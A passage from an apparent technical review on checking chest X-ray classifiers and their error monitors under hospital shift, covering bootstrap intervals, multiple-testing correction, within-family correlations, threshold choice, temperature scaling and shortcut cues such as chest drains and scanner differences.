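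Much of the reversal probably comes from pooling different findings. When each finding was scored separately, the median AUROC of enrichment was 0.51 on ChestX-ray14 and 0.53 in Hanoi, compared with 0.484 and 0.618 when findings were pooled. Some findings produce more concentrated maps than others, and the networks reported a different mix of findings at each hospital.

Label quality is another possible cause. DenseNet-121 identified findings better on the Hanoi images than on ChestX-ray14, its source dataset, with an average AUROC of 0.893 against 0.829. Five radiologists agreed on the Hanoi labels, whereas software extracted the ChestX-ray14 labels from written reports. Some of the network's apparent errors on ChestX-ray14 may therefore be correct findings that the software missed. A monitor trained on such errors learns the software's mistakes as well as the network's.

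Two external sources cannot represent every kind of shift. A developer should list the changes a hospital might bring, such as a new scanner, an older population or a disease absent from training, and keep all examples of at least one of these changes out of training and tuning. The robot and language-model monitors that failed under a new shift had looked reliable until researchers ran this test.

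### Report uncertainty for patients and for models

The 262,008 decisions on ChestX-ray14 come from only 6,161 patients, about 43 decisions per patient, so treating them as independent would make the confidence intervals too narrow. Chapagai and colleagues used a patient-level bootstrap, drawing 6,161 patients at random with replacement and including all of a patient's decisions each time that patient was drawn. They repeated this 1,000 times and took the range of the middle 95% of results as the interval. They evaluated both detectors on the same samples, so the intervals in the table apply directly to the difference between them.

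Results in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (Zhang, Lam and colleagues, 2026) show why an interval for the difference is needed. The researchers trained a DenseNet-121 and a ResNet-50 on CheXpert. For collapsed lung, DenseNet had the higher AUROC on CheXpert (0.935 against 0.914), but ResNet had the higher AUROC on MIMIC-CXR (0.836 against 0.810). Zhang and colleagues conclude that the best model on the source dataset was not the best elsewhere. But this reversal could be due to chance, because the CheXpert test set had only 202 films and the two models' intervals overlap on both datasets (on CheXpert, 0.872 to 0.989 for DenseNet and 0.809 to 0.989 for ResNet).

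Bootstrapping over patients measures only the uncertainty due to which patients were sampled. Chapagai and colleagues trained each network once, so their intervals do not show how much the result would change after retraining or with data from a fourth source.

Testing many findings raises the risk of a false positive; with ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one is 40%. The Holm correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on. Chapagai and colleagues applied it when they tested whether enrichment had changed between hospitals. For DenseNet-121, enrichment fell significantly for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi. The maps had clearly shifted, but they did not identify the errors. Activations can similarly shift and trigger an alarm without any loss of accuracy.

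When the measure ranks models, the sample size is the number of models. For a correlation $r$ over $n$ independent models, an approximate 95% interval is

$$\tanh\left(\text{artanh}(r)\pm\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right).$$

The function artanh stretches the scale near -1 and 1 so that the uncertainty is roughly the same everywhere, and tanh converts the result back. With $r=0.6$ and $n=15$, artanh gives 0.693 and the 95% margin of error is $1.96/\sqrt{12}=0.566$. The interval runs from 0.127 to 1.259, which converts back to 0.13 to 0.85, so the true correlation could be anywhere from almost nothing to very strong. The interval is slightly wider for a rank correlation.

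Models that share an architecture are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. If the 15 models are five architectures with three random seeds each, and the seeds hardly matter, there are effectively five models, and the interval runs from -0.60 to 0.97.

A shared architecture can also create a correlation that is useless for choosing a model. Consider nine models from three families.

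| Family | Measure | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 62%, 61%, 60% |
| B | 4, 5, 6 | 72%, 71%, 70% |
| C | 7, 8, 9 | 82%, 81%, 80% |

The rank correlation across all nine models is 0.8, but within each family it is -1. A developer choosing among the three models in family C who picks the one with the highest value therefore gets the worst of them.

*Post-mortem on a deep learning contest* (2021) documents such a reversal in real networks. Two measures computed from the weights trended one way among networks of the same depth and the opposite way when the analysis combined all depths. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) compared 48 ImageNet models, all with the ResNet-50 architecture. They tested measures of network behaviour, such as reliance on shape rather than texture, and many correlations from earlier studies no longer held.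 They did not test activation measures, but those also differ between architectures.

The remedy is to report the correlation within each family as well as overall. Gavrikov and Keuper also used a permutation test, which randomly reassigns the measure's values to the models many times and counts how often the resulting correlation is as strong as the real one. When a study includes several families, shuffling only within each family prevents differences between families from producing a significant result. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) judges measures by their worst case over many training settings instead of their average. Every measure it compared ranked networks wrongly in at least one setting.

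### Set the threshold on separate data

A hospital cannot tell from an AUROC how many warnings to expect. Suppose a network fails on 50 of 1,000 scans, and a monitor has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It flags 40 of the 50 failures and 95 of the 950 correct results, so 30% of the 135 flagged scans are failures. Ten failures remain among the other 865 scans, an error rate of 1.2%, compared with 5% overall.

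A smaller share of the same monitor's flags are correct when errors are rarer. With 10 failures in 1,000 scans, it would raise 107 flags, and only eight would be correct. The sensitivity estimate is also uncertain. If a monitor catches 40 of 50 failures in a test, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 66% to 90%.

A threshold chosen at one hospital can fail at another even when the model still ranks cases well. Chapagai and colleagues chose a diagnostic threshold for each finding on ChestX-ray14. At Stanford, DenseNet-121 still ranked films well for fluid in the lungs, with an AUROC of 0.83, but its sensitivity at that threshold fell from 0.424 to 0.008, which means it missed nearly every case.

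Adjusting confidence on the original data can make a network more confident in its errors on new data. Zhang and colleagues used temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a constant chosen to make its probabilities match the observed frequencies. The constants they fitted on CheXpert were all below 1, so dividing by them pushed probabilities towards 0 or 1. On MIMIC-CXR, this raised the average confidence of wrong predictions for both networks and both findings, for example from 0.833 to 0.864 for ResNet-50 on collapsed lung. AUROC stays the same because the scaling doesn't change the order of the scans. But under a rule that sends only scans with confidence below 0.85 to a doctor, more of the errors would go unchecked.

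In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) compared ways of choosing the threshold for 24 monitors of photograph classifiers. They tested each monitor on nine changes, including blur, unfamiliar classes and deliberate attacks, and used separate images to choose and test each threshold. Thresholds worked best when the data used to choose them included the change the monitor would face, but developers rarely know that change beforehand. When the data did not include it, in-distribution data alone worked better than in-distribution data mixed with a variety of other changes, provided that the threshold balanced sensitivity against specificity.

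A study that tunes its threshold on half of the new hospital's labelled scans and tests it on the other half measures how well the monitor works after local tuning. That result is useful, but it does not show how well the monitor would work on the day the hospital installs it, before any tuning.

Tuning also takes many cases. *ShiftGuard* (2026) tested rules that accept an image only if the error rate among accepted images is very likely below 5%. A rule combining confidence, entropy and activation distance could not meet this standard when it was set using 250 images. Even with no errors, a developer needs 59 accepted images to conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. The guarantee applies only to images from the same source as those used to set the rule, and all of the *ShiftGuard* experiments used in-distribution data.

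### Shortcuts that hold only at the training hospital

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no reliable connection to the disease. A hospital code in the corner of a radiograph can be one if that hospital treats sicker patients. A chest drain is another, because doctors insert drains to treat a collapsed lung. A network that relies on drains will detect collapsed lungs in patients who have already been diagnosed but miss them in patients who still need a diagnosis.

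A network's activations can look good at the training hospital even when it relies on a shortcut, such as the text marker in the earlier example. If the marker unit's activation is close to 1 on films with the disease and close to 0 on healthy ones, the two classes form tight, well-separated groups and confidence is high. At a hospital without markers, the network misses the disease. The misread films lie in the middle of the healthy group, so their Mahalanobis distance is too small to flag the errors.

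Researchers therefore need to know which images contain the cue. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier DenseNet-121 that detected collapsed lungs with an AUROC of 0.940 on films with drains and 0.770 on films without. The researchers looked for shortcuts in MedCLIP, a model pretrained on chest radiographs and medical text. They froze its ResNet-50 image encoder and trained 17 linear probes, one after each of its 16 blocks and one on the final averaged activations. The tasks were to detect collapsed lungs in ChestX-ray14 and PadChest, and enlarged hearts in PadChest.

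The last probe had an AUROC of 0.839 for collapsed lung on ChestX-ray14, with 0.840 for films with drains and 0.812 for films without. This gap is much smaller than the earlier one, perhaps partly because the drain labels were poor. A program had assigned the drain labels for films without a collapsed lung. Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images and found drains in three that the program had labelled as having none.

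The scanner results for collapsed lung in PadChest are more suspicious. The AUROC was 0.801 on films from Philips machines and 0.852 on films from Imaging Dynamics machines, but 0.875 on all films together. The pooled value is higher than both because the probe ranked pairs of films from different machines more accurately than pairs from the same machine. The published case counts imply an AUROC of between 0.94 and 0.99 for ranking Philips films with a collapsed lung above Imaging Dynamics films without one. In the training data, the condition was almost eight times as common on Philips films, so recognising the machine would help the probe rank these pairs correctly. The patients may also have differed between machines, and only 82 test films showed a collapsed lung, four of them from Imaging Dynamics. Still, a hospital with only Philips machines should expect an AUROC nearer to 0.80 than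 0.875.

Pedersen and colleagues also examined how deep in the network shortcuts appear. In earlier experiments with artificial cues, noise spread over the whole image affected probes in early layers, while a small red square affected those in later layers. For collapsed lung on ChestX-ray14, confidence stayed low until block 13 and then rose most on films with the disease, which is consistent with a shortcut based on a small object such as a drain. On PadChest, confidence rose at block 3 for both machines, which is consistent with a difference in image noise.

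This evidence is suggestive at best. Confidence on ChestX-ray14 also rose late for diseased films without drains, as it would if the later layers simply recognised the disease. Confidence was measured as the probability's distance from 0.5, so it does not show whether a drain pushed the probe towards the disease or away from it. Imaging Dynamics films also have an "R" marker in the corner, and Pedersen and colleagues say they cannot separate its effect from that of image noise using their curves.

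Saliency maps can also suggest that a network relies on a shortcut. Zhang and colleagues examined 18 X-rays on which their DenseNet-121 had confidently and correctly detected a collapsed lung. Grad-CAM highlighted the upper right lung in 15 of them, and in all eight confident false positives. They suspect that the network learned where collapsed lungs tend to occur in CheXpert. Because this region is inside the chest, all eight errors would probably have passed a check based on anatomical enrichment.

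Finding a component that responds to a cue does not prove that the diagnosis depends on it. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, found an attention head that, in 62% of 200 chest radiographs, focused on the top left corner, where labels often appear. When they replaced the text with realistic image texture, the head's attention to the lungs rose by about half in the affected images and hardly changed in the others. The pattern remained in 121 of 123 affected images after further training of the whole network.

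Muhumuza and Kalenzi then disabled the head in a classifier trained on chest radiographs. The classifier's prediction changed for 4.9% of the affected images and 5.2% of the others. When they disabled two more heads as well, these figures rose to 9.8% and 11.7%. They conclude that other parts of the network carry the same information, so tests of the output cannot reveal the shortcut. The results are equally consistent with a simpler explanation, that the classifier does not use the text. The head was already present when the network had been trained only on photographs and had not yet learned any diagnosis. A more direct test is to remove the text from the radiograph and check whether the diagnosis changes, as Anthony and Kamnitsas did with rulers in skin images.
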